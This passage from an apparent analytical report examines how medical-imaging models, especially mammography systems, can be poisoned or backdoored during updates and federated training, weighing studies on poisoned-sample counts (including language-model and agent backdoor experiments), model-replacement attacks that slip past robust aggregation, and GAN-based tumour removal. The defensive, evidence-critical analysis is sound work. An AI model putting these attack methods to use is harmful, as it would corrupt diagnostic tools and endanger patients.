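Labels may also be less reliable in an update. Tsue and colleagues counted an examination as cancer if a biopsy found a malignant tumour within 12 months or if doctors already knew of the cancer. They generally counted it as normal only if two years of follow-up showed no cancer, and they excluded examinations that met neither condition. A vendor that wants to use last month's mammograms cannot wait two years, so it may take the labels from routine radiology reports. If interval cancers were as common as in the MASAI trial's standard group, about 18 of every 10,000 recently screened women would be diagnosed with cancer after a normal report, and the update would train the model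 to treat their mammograms as normal.

That error is accidental and small. But reports written for patient care pass through more hands than a research archive with a panel of expert readers. Anyone able to edit the reports, or the program that turns their wording into labels, could tamper with what the model learns without opening an image.

The accepted starting model can create false confidence too. If it already contains a backdoor, the new version may inherit it even if none of the examples in the update have been tampered with. Even a clean starting model's good record is little evidence of how the new examples have changed it. The AUC test in the MammoScreen 4 plan would catch a broad loss of quality, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test images.

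### When old data and retraining help

A vendor can mix old images into the update or retrain the whole model. For an update of 10,000 images, 250 of them altered, the table shows how each choice would change the share of altered images and affect a backdoor already in the old model. The shares are calculated, and the last column is inferred from how training works and from the experiments described below.

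| What the vendor does | Share of altered images in the new training data | Backdoor already in the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trains further on the 10,000 new images only | 2.5% | May weaken, but can survive |
| Adds 90,000 retained old images | 0.25% | May weaken, unless the old images include the altered ones that created it |
| Trains from the start on the new images and a million old ones | About 0.025% | Disappears with the old weights, unless the altered images are still in the archive |

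Retained data help most against false labels on ordinary-looking images, because correctly labeled images of the same kind offset their effect. The retained data help less against a backdoor, since no untampered image contains the trigger. Full retraining removes whatever was wrong with the old weights, provided that the vendor does not start from the same pretrained file. But if nobody has found the altered examples, the model trains on them again, and a vendor that treats its archive as the trusted copy will repeat the damage in every version.

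Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well a backdoor survives further training on clean data. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored model for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a comparison model that had never been backdoored, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor was therefore much weaker than before, but it still had an effect after retraining on another country's signs and a different set of categories.

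*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found, more encouragingly, that further training on a small set of trusted, clean images could greatly reduce a backdoor's effect across a range of models, even if the defender did not know how the attack worked. The results may differ because Gu and colleagues left the earlier layers of their network unchanged, as developers often do when they adapt a model. A vendor that retrains only the last layers may therefore keep more of an old backdoor than one that retrains the whole network.

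### Do 100 to 500 altered samples always suffice?

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI systems regardless of dataset size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. If they are right, a bigger dataset gives no protection. They argue that a model learns from repeated exposure. Over three to five passes through the data, 250 altered samples expose it to the false rule 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean samples there are.

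The claim that the number of altered samples matters more than their share needs different evidence from the claim that 100 to 500 altered samples are enough to corrupt a model, including one for medical images.

The best support for the first part comes from language models, which learn to continue written text. A preprint of the Abtahi paper, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), says that research from October 2025 confirmed that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters. That research is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. It worked in every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models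 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents, so even this experiment fails to support the bottom of the 100-to-500 range.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which is closer to an incremental update. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. If mammography models behaved the same way, 250 altered images would be about as dangerous in a small update as in a large one. If their share of the training data mattered more than their number, they would be more dangerous in the small update. Either way, a small update would be no safer if the attacker got the same number of images into it.

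But the experiments used text documents rather than mammograms, and the team says it studied only a narrow subset of backdoors. It had not tested whether these would survive the further training that commercial language models receive, though it found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of them.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the training data did not, but it contradicts the claim that 500 are always enough. It tested a backdoor in a language-model agent, a program that can operate other software, in 161 training runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number needed therefore seems to depend on what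 the model has to learn.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe computer programs, also points out that extra clean samples may weaken a backdoor by adding training steps unrelated to it. However, the study reports success rates above 80% with only 0.09% of samples poisoned, so a backdoor can still work when nearly all the training data is clean.

The evidence for images is weaker than the Abtahi paper suggests. Its summary of experiments says that 100 to 500 altered samples achieve 70% to 95% success against the type of neural network common in radiology, in datasets of 10,000 to one million images. It cites the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* for this. The original 2017 version tested digits and traffic signs, not medical images, and measured altered images as a share of the training data. Gu and colleagues report there that the digit attack succeeded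 even when this share was only 10%, which would be about 6,000 images in the standard set of 60,000 digits, far more than 500. They did not repeat the attack on datasets of different sizes, which would be necessary to support a claim about dataset size.

A second entry in the summary concerns vision transformers, a newer type of image model. Its main reference dates from 2018, two years before researchers introduced vision transformers. The reference may still show that neural networks are vulnerable in general, but it cannot have measured how many samples this type of model needs. The references cited beside the figures do not establish the range, though Abtahi and colleagues list further studies in an appendix that may better support some of the figures.

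*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) argues that the percentage of altered data is a poor way to compare attacks, because success can vary strongly with the size of the dataset even when the percentage stays the same. It does not follow that altering a fixed number of samples always works.

A few hundred altered images can be enough to plant a backdoor in an image model, but the success of attacks on training data also depends on the network, the training method and how much the images are changed. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated several published attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. One backdoor attack with 500 altered images, 1% of the set, succeeded in 86% of trials. Another with 800 altered images succeeded in 69% of trials under the original conditions, but in as few as 18% on a more widely used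 network. Every attack they tested became less effective when they allowed only smaller changes to the images. Two attacks that target single pictures and need no trigger fell from about 90% success to 51% and 19% when the training program randomly flipped and cropped the images, a routine step in developing image models.

Models that handle images and text together show a similar sensitivity. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) retested image triggers that had worked poorly with 1% of the data poisoned, this time poisoning about 5%. All of them then worked reliably, although the effect on the model's ordinary performance varied. The table compares the amounts of altered data in the main experiments.

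| Experiment | Training data | Altered examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Text documents | 100 or 250 | Failed with 100, worked with 250 |
| *SilentCall* | Text for a language-model agent | 25 to 3,181 | Never worked below 750, often from about 1,000 |
| Gu and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 10% of the data | Worked |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Digits and clothing | 5% to 20%, or about 400 to 1,600 images | 97% to 100% success |
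| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Small photographs | 500 images, or 1% | 86% success under the original conditions |
| *BackdoorVLM* | Images with text | 1% or about 5% | Some triggers weak at 1%, all reliable at about 5% |

The smallest amount of bad data in the Khan and Abusaqer experiment, about 400 images, falls within the range of 100 to 500. But it was also 5% of the training data, so the result cannot show whether the number of images or their share of the data mattered. Only an experiment that varies both can separate them, and the two in the table that did so used text.

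None of these experiments used mammograms, and their results apply only in part to mammography models. A limited search of preprints found no study that had poisoned the training data of such a model, though one could exist in a medical journal or at a conference. A digit in these experiments has 784 pixels, while the mammograms that Tsue and colleagues gave their model had about 2.1 million each, even after the team shrank them. The team also erased everything outside the breast before training, which would remove some planted marks along with the lettering. A tumour may occupy a tiny part of the image, and the model combines several views into one score for each woman. These differences could make poisoning harder or easier, and nobody can calculate the net effect from experiments on digits.

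A vendor can therefore reasonably assume that a few hundred altered images could be enough to corrupt a model, and that a large archive is no defence by itself. Telling a hospital that 250 images will corrupt any mammography model would go too far. To establish a number, researchers would have to train the same mammography model on datasets of several sizes, vary the number of altered images separately, and repeat each run to see how much the result changes by chance.

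### The hospital scenarios are hypothetical

Abtahi and colleagues illustrate their claim with eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems. In the one closest to mammography, an insider with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 altered images to a dataset of one million. A model trained to detect pneumonia then misses it in certain groups of patients, and doctors mistake the errors for known inequalities in care. The researchers call their scenarios analytical threat models and say that the detection times, numbers of patients affected and success rates rest partly on expert judgement. Their estimate that such an attack would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months is one of these judgements.

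The pneumonia scenario also depends on a model that retrains continuously on images from the hospital. The commercial mammography products in the FDA records reach hospitals as fixed versions, so altered images would first have to enter the data that a vendor collects for its next release. The vendor could then examine them by source. In another example from the paper, one of 50 institutions contributes 20,000 samples to a shared dataset of a million, and 250 of that institution's samples are poisoned. The paper describes this 0.025% of the dataset as invisible to statistical checks, but the share among the institution's own samples is 1.25%, fifty times as high.

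## What changes when hospitals train a model together?

A vendor that collects mammograms from 50 hospitals can search each hospital's images and labels for signs of tampering. In federated learning, the hospitals keep their images and send only model changes to a central server, so the vendor has no images to search. Each hospital also has a more direct influence on the model, because someone who controls its computers can alter the model changes it sends without having to create false training examples.

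Hospitals may accept these risks because pooling patients' images takes lengthy approvals, and privacy rules can prevent it altogether.

### One round of training

Training consists of many rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own mammograms, often for a single pass through them.
3. Each hospital subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is its update, which it sends to the server with the number of images it used.
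4. The server averages the updates, giving hospitals with more images more influence, and adds the result to the old weights.

The usual rule for the last step is federated averaging:

w(new) = w(old) + s₁ × u₁ + s₂ × u₂ + … + s_K × u_K

Here K is the number of hospitals, u₁ is the first hospital's update and s₁ is its share of all the training images. If the first hospital has n₁ images, then s₁ = n₁/(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K). The shares add up to 1.

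Hospitals' shares of the training data can be very unequal. Roth, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning for Breast Density Classification*, trained a model on 99,550 mammograms at seven sites. The largest site had 44,115 images and the smallest had 4,021. If the largest site raised one of the model's weights by 0.10 and the others left it alone, that weight would rise by about 0.044 in the joint model. The same change at the smallest site would raise it by only 0.004.

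### Which mammography models have hospitals trained this way?

The Roth model sorted mammograms into four classes of breast density, the amount of glandular tissue in the breast, rather than looking for cancer. Density matters because dense tissue can hide tumours. *Medical Imaging Applications of Federated Learning*, a review, credits the team with the first use of federated learning in breast cancer classification, but mistakes about density are easier to make and less dangerous than mistakes about cancer.

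Roth and colleagues measured agreement with radiologists on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joint training raised the sites' average score from 0.64 to 0.68 on their own test images and from 0.18 to 0.26 on each other's. These scores are for versions of the model that each site picked for working well on its own data. The single joint model scored between 0.09 and 0.52, and the team judged it not close to acceptable at any site.

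Later projects also focused on breast density. *MammoFL* (2022) trained models at two institutions and found that they worked nearly as well on new data as models trained on the pooled images. *Fair Evaluation of Federated Learning Algorithms for Automated Breast Density Classification* (Schmidt, Bearce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that the American College of Radiology, the US National Cancer Institute and the chip company NVIDIA held in 2022.

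A project in Greece and Serbia came closer to cancer detection. Tzortzis, Gutierrez-Torre and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generalizable Federated Learning in medical imaging*, trained a model to predict BI-RADS categories, the scale on which radiologists record how suspicious a mammogram looks. Data providers in Athens and Novi Sad trained the model on their own computers, and one in Thessaloniki only tested it. Together, the three had 994 images from 294 patients. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.55 in Athens, 0.74 in Novi Sad and 0.56 in Thessaloniki. The project tested the method on real hospital networks, but the model was far from ready for use with patients.

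A limited search found no federated mammography model in clinical use as of late 2026, but one could exist, because vendors publish few details of how they train their products. The risks in this section therefore concern a method that screening programmes may come to depend on, rather than one they are known to use now.

### How far can one hospital move the model?

If ten hospitals have equal numbers of images, the server multiplies each hospital's update by 0.1 before adding it to the joint model. An attacker at one hospital can offset this by making their update ten times as large, so that the server adds the attacker's entire change. The server also adds the other nine updates, but late in training these tend to be small and partly cancel each other, so the joint model ends up close to the one the attacker prepared.

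This argument comes from Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, who named the attack "model replacement". They tested it on small photographs and on a program that predicts the next word in a text. A single participant in a single round could plant a backdoor that worked 100% of the time immediately afterwards. In the word experiment, which had 80,000 participants, eight attackers who altered their updates achieved a 50% success rate. Attackers who could only alter their training data needed 400 participants, fifty times as many, to reach the same rate.

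The server can restore the limit by shrinking any update that is too large. It measures the update's length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and, if that exceeds a set maximum, scales every change down by the same factor. If the maximum equals the length of an ordinary update, one of ten hospitals can move the model by at most a tenth of that length in each round, whatever it sends.

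The limit applies to each round separately, though. An attacker who pushed in the same direction for ten rounds could move the model by the full length of an ordinary update, unless the honest hospitals' training pushed it back. In a project with 300 rounds, a size limit slows an attack and gives defenders more time to notice it, but does not remove the danger. A very strict limit would also slow down the honest hospitals' training.

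The image counts need protection too. In the procedure that Roth and colleagues describe, each site reports how much training it has done, and the server calculates the shares from these reports. If the smallest site falsely multiplied its figure by ten, its share would rise from 4% to about 30%, even with a limit on the length of updates. The partners can prevent this by agreeing on the shares before training starts.

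Bagdasaryan and colleagues had in mind training across phones, where anyone can join and nobody knows who the participants are. Hospitals in a joint project know each other and sign contracts, so an outsider would first have to break into a member's computers or recruit someone who works there. But each hospital has far more influence on the model than a phone does, because it may be one of seven participants, or one of two, rather than one of many thousands.

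### How can a server limit the effect of a bad update?

Robust aggregation combines updates using a rule that a few extreme ones cannot dominate. The table applies several such rules to one weight in a model trained by ten equally sized hospitals. Nine honest hospitals propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. The tenth is malicious and proposes −20.

| Rule | What the server does | Resulting change |
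|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds all ten and divides by ten | −1.1 |
| Size limit of 1.5 | Shrinks −20 to −1.5, then averages | 0.75 |
| Median | Takes the middle of the sorted values | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest, then averages the rest | 0.975 |
| Distance-based filtering | Drops updates that lie far from the others | 1.0 |

With a plain average, the malicious hospital reverses the direction of the change. All the other rules keep the change positive, and three of them almost eliminate that hospital's influence.

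A median or trimmed mean treats each of a real model's millions of weights separately, so different hospitals may supply the middle value for different weights. Distance-based filtering compares whole updates. One well-known version, Krum, calculates how far each update is from its nearest neighbours, keeps the update with the smallest total distance and discards the rest.

These rules work only if enough hospitals are honest. A median fails once half of the hospitals are malicious, and a trimmed mean fails if attackers outnumber the values it drops at each end. Krum needs at least five hospitals to withstand one attacker. With two hospitals, as in the training by Tzortzis and colleagues, the median is the same as the average and gives no protection.

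An ordinary median also gives every hospital equal weight, regardless of size. In the Roth project, the site with 4% of the images would have counted as much as the site with 44%. This limits the damage a corrupted large site could do, but it also loses much of the benefit of including a large site.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows which check the server uses can prepare an update that passes it. In their tests, Krum even made the attack more effective. Krum keeps only the update that looks most typical, so if that is the malicious one, it becomes the whole result. A defence that stops a crude attack in an experiment may therefore fail against an attacker who has studied it.

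### What have experiments on medical images found?

The experiments below used brain scans, heart scans, chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin photographs. They show that the mechanisms work on medical images, but their figures do not apply directly to mammography.

*Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025) examined how little an attacker would have to change. Earlier studies had mostly measured the damage, but this one also considered how much the images are altered and how easily detection methods could spot the attack. The attack alters the parts of an image that matter most to the model's decision, and adjusts its strength to stay inconspicuous. The researchers tested it on three public collections: chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and other conditions, slides of lymph node tissue, and photographs of skin lesions.

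The abstract reports 44.49% less test accuracy, with 24% of the distortion budget and lower visibility than other attacks. This could mean that accuracy fell by 44.49 percentage points or by 44.49% of its original value. A model that was originally 90% accurate would drop to about 46% in the first case and about 50% in the second. The abstract does not give the number of hospitals or the share that were malicious for this figure, and both are needed to estimate the risk for a federation of ten.

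The result is still a reason not to check only for heavily altered images, since small changes in the right places may do more harm. However, ordinary testing would reveal a loss of accuracy this large, and the experiment does not show how easily an attacker could cause a smaller loss that would go unnoticed.

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of a defence with plain averaging. Their model turns brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. Four centres with 14 to 29 patients each trained the model, and a fifth, with 23 patients, was used only for testing. The team corrupted one training centre at a time by mixing random noise into its images at three strengths, so a quarter of the training centres were always malicious. The table gives the average error at the fifth centre in Hounsfield units, the CT scale on which water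 is 0 and air is −1,000. The ranges cover the four choices of corrupted centre.

| Corrupted centre's images | Error with averaging | Error with median |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 107 | 109 |
| 10% noise | 104 to 121 | 108 to 111 |
| 50% noise | 117 to 207 | 114 to 119 |
| Nothing but noise | 192 to 787 | 111 to 131 |

When one centre trained on pure noise, averaging made the model useless, but using the median prevented most of the damage. The worst results came from corrupting the two centres with the most patients, as expected from the averaging formula. Even with the median, when the largest centre trained on pure noise, the error at one of the other centres was about 30 units higher than normal.

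At 10% noise, the median's advantage was smaller, and plain averaging did slightly better at some of the training centres. Raggio and colleagues suggest that this much noise may be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between scanners. They did not test a backdoor or an attacker who enlarged the update, so the experiment shows how the median performs when a centre has bad data but otherwise follows the rules.

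*Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing* (Coduri, 2025), a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, tested backdoors in two standard image networks trained to classify brain tumours on MRI scans. The tests varied the number of malicious participants and the share of poisoned images. The backdoor succeeded almost 100% of the time when participants retrained all the layers, while accuracy on clean images stayed high, but the networks strongly resisted it when participants retrained only the final layers. In the comparable tests without federated learning, with 10% of the images poisoned, retraining only the final layers lowered the success rate from 99.89% to 9.27% for one network and from 98.90% to 30.68% for the other.

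Retraining only the last layers can preserve a backdoor already in the starting model, as the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues showed, but it kept a new backdoor out in Coduri's experiments. A federation that trusts its starting model could therefore benefit from retraining only those layers, though a model first trained on ordinary photographs may need more layers retrained to read mammograms well.

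Kim and Yoo describe another defence in *Data Poisoning Attack Defense and Evolutionary Domain Adaptation*. Their 2025 system, AdaShield-FL, outlines parts of the heart on MRI scans. They assume that an outside attacker has altered the images at more than 25% of the participants to make the joint model worse. Each participant sends the server its update and a record of how its training error changed over time. In their experiments, error at a corrupted participant tended to fall more slowly and fluctuate more, and a small neural network on the server learned to recognise this pattern.

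The server then leaves the suspicious participant out of the average but does not expel it. The participant's software tries to remove the alterations from its images and trains on the cleaned versions. This is useful in medicine, where excluding a hospital also excludes its patients. Kim and Yoo report that the system outperformed other federated methods on heart scans. The system's weakness is that the server relies on a record that the participant supplies. The record is informative if the attacker has only changed images, but someone who controls the hospital's training software could presumably falsify it.

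Joint training also gives every participant a copy of the model. In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) used brain MRI scans and lymph node slides to examine what one malicious participant out of three could do with its copy. The attacker used it to design adversarial images that would mislead the joint model. Robust aggregation cannot prevent this, because the attacker may send completely honest updates.

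### Why can an honest hospital look malicious?

A filter that removes unusual updates works on the assumption that honest hospitals send similar ones, but their updates often differ. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* lists the reasons: hospitals differ in their scanners and settings, their patients, and how they label images.

Suppose the tenth hospital in the example above is honest but is the only one using a certain X-ray machine, and training on its images gives a change of −1, while the others get about +1. The median is still 1.0 and the trimmed mean is still 0.975. Both rules discard the hospital's contribution just as they discarded the attacker's, and the finished model may then work poorly for that hospital's patients.

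One of the seven sites in the Roth project was like this. It had almost no mammograms in the second-lowest density class, because its clinical protocol required different labelling, and it mixed ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis images. The joint model scored only 0.09 there, barely above chance. Even without such a protocol, Roth and colleagues cite research in which individual radiologists rated between 6.3% and 84.5% of mammograms as dense. A server could easily wrongly flag a hospital with strict readers as one that was falsifying labels.

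Testing one hospital's model on another hospital's images would not reliably reveal tampering either, because honestly trained models can also do badly on them. Before the joint training, the Roth sites' models averaged 0.64 on their own images but 0.18 on those of other sites, and some combinations of model and site scored no better than chance.

The project by Tzortzis and colleagues had an accidental failure that could have been mistaken for sabotage. In the first federated run, the F1 score for Athens was about 40% lower than when the same team trained on the pooled images. The score was lower because Athens had collected mammograms from several smaller hospitals with different machines, and some images contained printed labels, surgical clips or breast implants. The two training sites also used different ranges of brightness. After the team removed unsuitable images and standardised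 the rest, the Athens score came close to that of pooled training.

The team found the cause by consulting medical staff and examining images, which an automatic filter cannot do. It recommends that hospitals report the scanner type and settings with their data, and that each appoint a data manager to answer questions. A server could then compare an unusual update with those from hospitals that have similar machines before treating it as an attack. In a federation of seven hospitals, though, there may not be another with similar machines.

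These differences also help attackers. *Towards Robust Federated Learning* varied the share of malicious participants and the amount of poisoned data in medical imaging tasks, and found that greater differences between participants' data made the problem worse. When honest updates vary more, a filter has to be looser to keep them all, which gives a malicious update more room within the normal range.

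### Why does encryption hide bad updates?

Keeping the images at the hospital does not fully protect patients' privacy, because an update contains traces of the data behind it. Raggio and colleagues tested whether the server could tell which scans a centre had used in training. When given a candidate scan, the server could do this with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The test favoured the attacker, who already had the scans, but it shows why hospitals may not want anyone to see their individual updates.

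Secure aggregation is a form of encryption that reveals to the server only the total of the hospitals' changes. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to change one weight by 1, 2 and 30. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one partner adds to its change and the other subtracts. The numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C. A then sends 1 + 50 + 20 = 71, B sends 2 − 50 + 70 = 22, and C sends 30 − 20 − 70 = −60. When the server adds these, the secret numbers cancel out, leaving the correct total of 33.

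In the Raggio experiment, this lowered the AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56 with almost no effect on the quality of the artificial scans. But secure aggregation also prevents the server in the example from seeing that C's change was 30 while the others were 1 and 2, so the server has no separate values to sort, trim or compare. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes their attack easier, since the server can neither detect an abnormal update nor trace it to the participant who sent it.

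Some researchers do not address this conflict when they recommend defences. Raggio and colleagues call secure aggregation and the median complementary, but they tested them separately. A server that receives only an encrypted total cannot take an ordinary median. Tzortzis and colleagues also recommend both secure aggregation and attack detection such as Krum. Their own project used plain averaging and relied on data-sharing agreements between the partners. They say this would not count as secure in most situations because it assumes that neither the hospitals nor the server is malicious.

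Some measures ease the conflict. Enforcing a size limit on updates requires less information than computing their median, and each hospital could in principle attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit. Differential privacy combines a size limit with random noise, which makes it harder to identify individual patients or participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a version of it partly reduced the effect of their attack but also made the model less accurate at its main task.

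Unlike a network of phones, a small group of hospitals could also let one trusted organisation see the individual updates, under a contract that forbids using them to identify patients. That organisation could take the median of the updates and ask a hospital about a strange one. But it would also become a valuable target, because anyone who broke into it could see every hospital's updates and change the joint model.

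## What have tampering experiments on mammograms shown?

A limited search found several tampering experiments on mammograms. In all of them, researchers created adversarial images by altering the mammograms but did not tamper with the model. They used stored images and research software, so the results did not affect any woman's care.

Researchers have altered mammograms in two ways. Some edited the image so that a tumour disappeared or seemed to appear. Others added noise too faint for a person to see. A radiologist can still see a tumour under the noise, but cannot find one erased from the image.

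### Removing and inserting tumours

The two main editing experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks that train against each other. The generator alters images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the altered images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make more convincing changes.

Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, trained GANs on 680 mammograms from 334 patients and tested the altered images on three radiologists, not on an AI model. With images of 256 by 256 pixels, only one radiologist became noticeably worse at recognising cancer, possibly by chance. With images of 512 by 408 pixels, all three radiologists' AUCs for recognising cancer (where 0.5 is guessing) fell, from 0.77–0.84 to 0.59–0.69. But the generator left visible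 flaws in these larger images, and the radiologists, who knew roughly what flaws to expect, could pick out the altered ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.92 to 0.97).

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested both software and radiologists on larger images. The team, based mainly at the University of Pittsburgh, used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and the other 918 were still free of cancer at least a year later. The researchers trained a classifier on the images of 80% of the women and kept those of another 10% for the final test.

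This classifier was a research model with modest performance. Its AUC was 0.82, and at the team's threshold it correctly classified only 44 of the 74 cancer images in the test set.

The team trained one generator to remove signs of cancer and another to insert them, then ran an altered copy of every test image through the classifier at two image sizes.

| Image size in pixels | True diagnosis | Correct on the original image | Of these, wrong after the alteration |
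|---|---|---|---|
| 1,728 × 1,408 | Cancer | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| 1,728 × 1,408 | Normal | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| 1,024 × 832 | Cancer | 43 of 74 (58.1%) | 38 of 43 (88.4%) |
| 1,024 × 832 | Normal | 303 of 364 (83.2%) | 202 of 303 (66.7%) |

At the larger size, the alterations reversed 251 of 363 correct answers, or 69.1%. This combined figure mostly reflects the normal images, which outnumbered the cancer images by seven to one. The result for the cancer images was more worrying, as the classifier recognised only two of the 44 cancers after the generator had removed them.

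The classifier's answer of "normal" was a fair description of the image once the tumour was gone, and a better classifier might well have given the same answer. The experiment therefore shows the danger of letting someone change the images more than it shows a weakness in this particular model.

The figure of 42 out of 44 is also less precise than it looks, because the 74 cancer images came from about 37 women, with two views of each affected breast. The test also favoured the attack because the discriminator had almost the same structure as the classifier. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues think an attacker could train such generators on images from elsewhere, but they did not test this.

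The team had to shrink the images because GANs become unstable at high resolution. Even the larger size kept only 18% to 29% of the original pixels, so the experiment cannot show how convincing the changes would be at full resolution. The larger images fooled the classifier on cancers slightly more often than the smaller ones, but the difference was a few images.

### Could radiologists spot the altered images?

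Five breast imaging specialists, four radiologists and one trainee, then judged whether images were real. They could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure". The study had five sessions:

1. The readers looked at 100 images that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They judged another 100 real images without knowing that all of them were real.
3. They judged 436 images, about half of them altered.
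4. For training, they saw 100 real images, each beside its altered copy and a picture of the difference between the two. Nobody explained what to look for.
5. They judged 440 new images, about half of them altered.

The table compares the third and fifth sessions, before and after the training.

| Reader's experience | Altered images identified, before | After | Real images recognised, before | After |
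|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before the training, the readers identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. More experienced readers did not do better, and the two who spent the most time were the least accurate overall. The training helped two readers find more altered images, but one of them also rejected many more real ones. The trainee became much worse at finding alterations.

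The five readers averaged 64% correct answers both before and after the training, although Zhou, Zuley and colleagues write that it showed promise. The training may have made some readers more suspicious without making the group more accurate.

The images with removed tumours are the most relevant to missed cancers. Before the training, the readers identified 24% to 68% of these images, but the session included only 38.

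False alarms would make this kind of checking hard to use in a clinic, where nearly every image is real. The most accurate reader, who had seven years' experience, rejected 40% of the images in the second session, though all of them were real. In the third session, she rejected 6% of the real images. At that lower rate, she would reject about 240 of the 4,000 real images from 1,000 examinations.

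The readers did not have to say whether a woman had cancer, so the study did not measure how many diagnoses they would have missed. In practice, a radiologist can compare several views and often earlier mammograms. An erased tumour might still show in one of those images unless the attacker altered them all.

### Noise too faint to see

Designing harmful noise is like training in reverse. Training changes the weights w to reduce the error L(f(x; w), y). The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a small change d to the image x that makes the error as large as possible:

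maximise L(f(x + d; w), y), while keeping d below a size limit

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the error and shift many pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, whereas random noise changes pixels without regard to their effect. In tests on chest X-rays, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that a model still focused on the important regions after random noise was added, but not after an attack.

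Noise of this kind can reverse a mammography model's answers. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained a classifier on 1,696 breast lesions from 1,566 patients. The noise cut its accuracy from 76.4% to 23.9%, below the score of about 50% that guessing would have given.

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Shandong Wu, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, told UPMC (2021), the hospital group where the study took place, that his team was exploring it. *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Hao, Arefan and colleagues, 2024) later presented the team's version of this method, tested on images from the same 1,284 women and a Chinese dataset of 1,775 patients. Noise lowered an ordinary model's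 AUC from 0.69 to 0.59 on the Pittsburgh images and from 0.65 to 0.42 on the Chinese ones. The researchers then trained a model on equal numbers of clean and noisy images and rewarded it for using features closely tied to the diagnosis. Its AUC on noisy images was 0.68 for the Pittsburgh dataset and 0.67 for the Chinese one, and its performance on clean images did not suffer.

This is a good result for the defence, but the noise was much weaker in the test than in training. The models were also poor to begin with, as their AUC of 0.69 was well below the 0.82 that the 2021 classifier achieved on images from the same women.

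Some mammography models were harder to disrupt. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tested models on 9,173 mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The ordinary model's accuracy stayed above 50% until the noise was far stronger than the level they used for adversarial training. They suggest that high resolution makes attacks harder. That may be right, but 50% is low accuracy for a yes-or-no question, and the experiments do not measure noise on a common scale.

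### Models that compare mammograms over time

Some products, including Transpara 2.1.0, compare a new mammogram with earlier ones. This could make tampering harder, because an altered image would also have to be consistent with the woman's earlier mammograms. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, tested a research model that makes this comparison and found it still vulnerable to tampering.

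The researchers used images from 590 women, 293 with cancer and 297 without. These counts come from the preprint. In the published version, which has the same title, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe all 590 women as breast cancer patients. Each woman had two examinations about a year apart, and the earlier one was always normal. The images showed one view of one breast and measured only 350 by 400 pixels.

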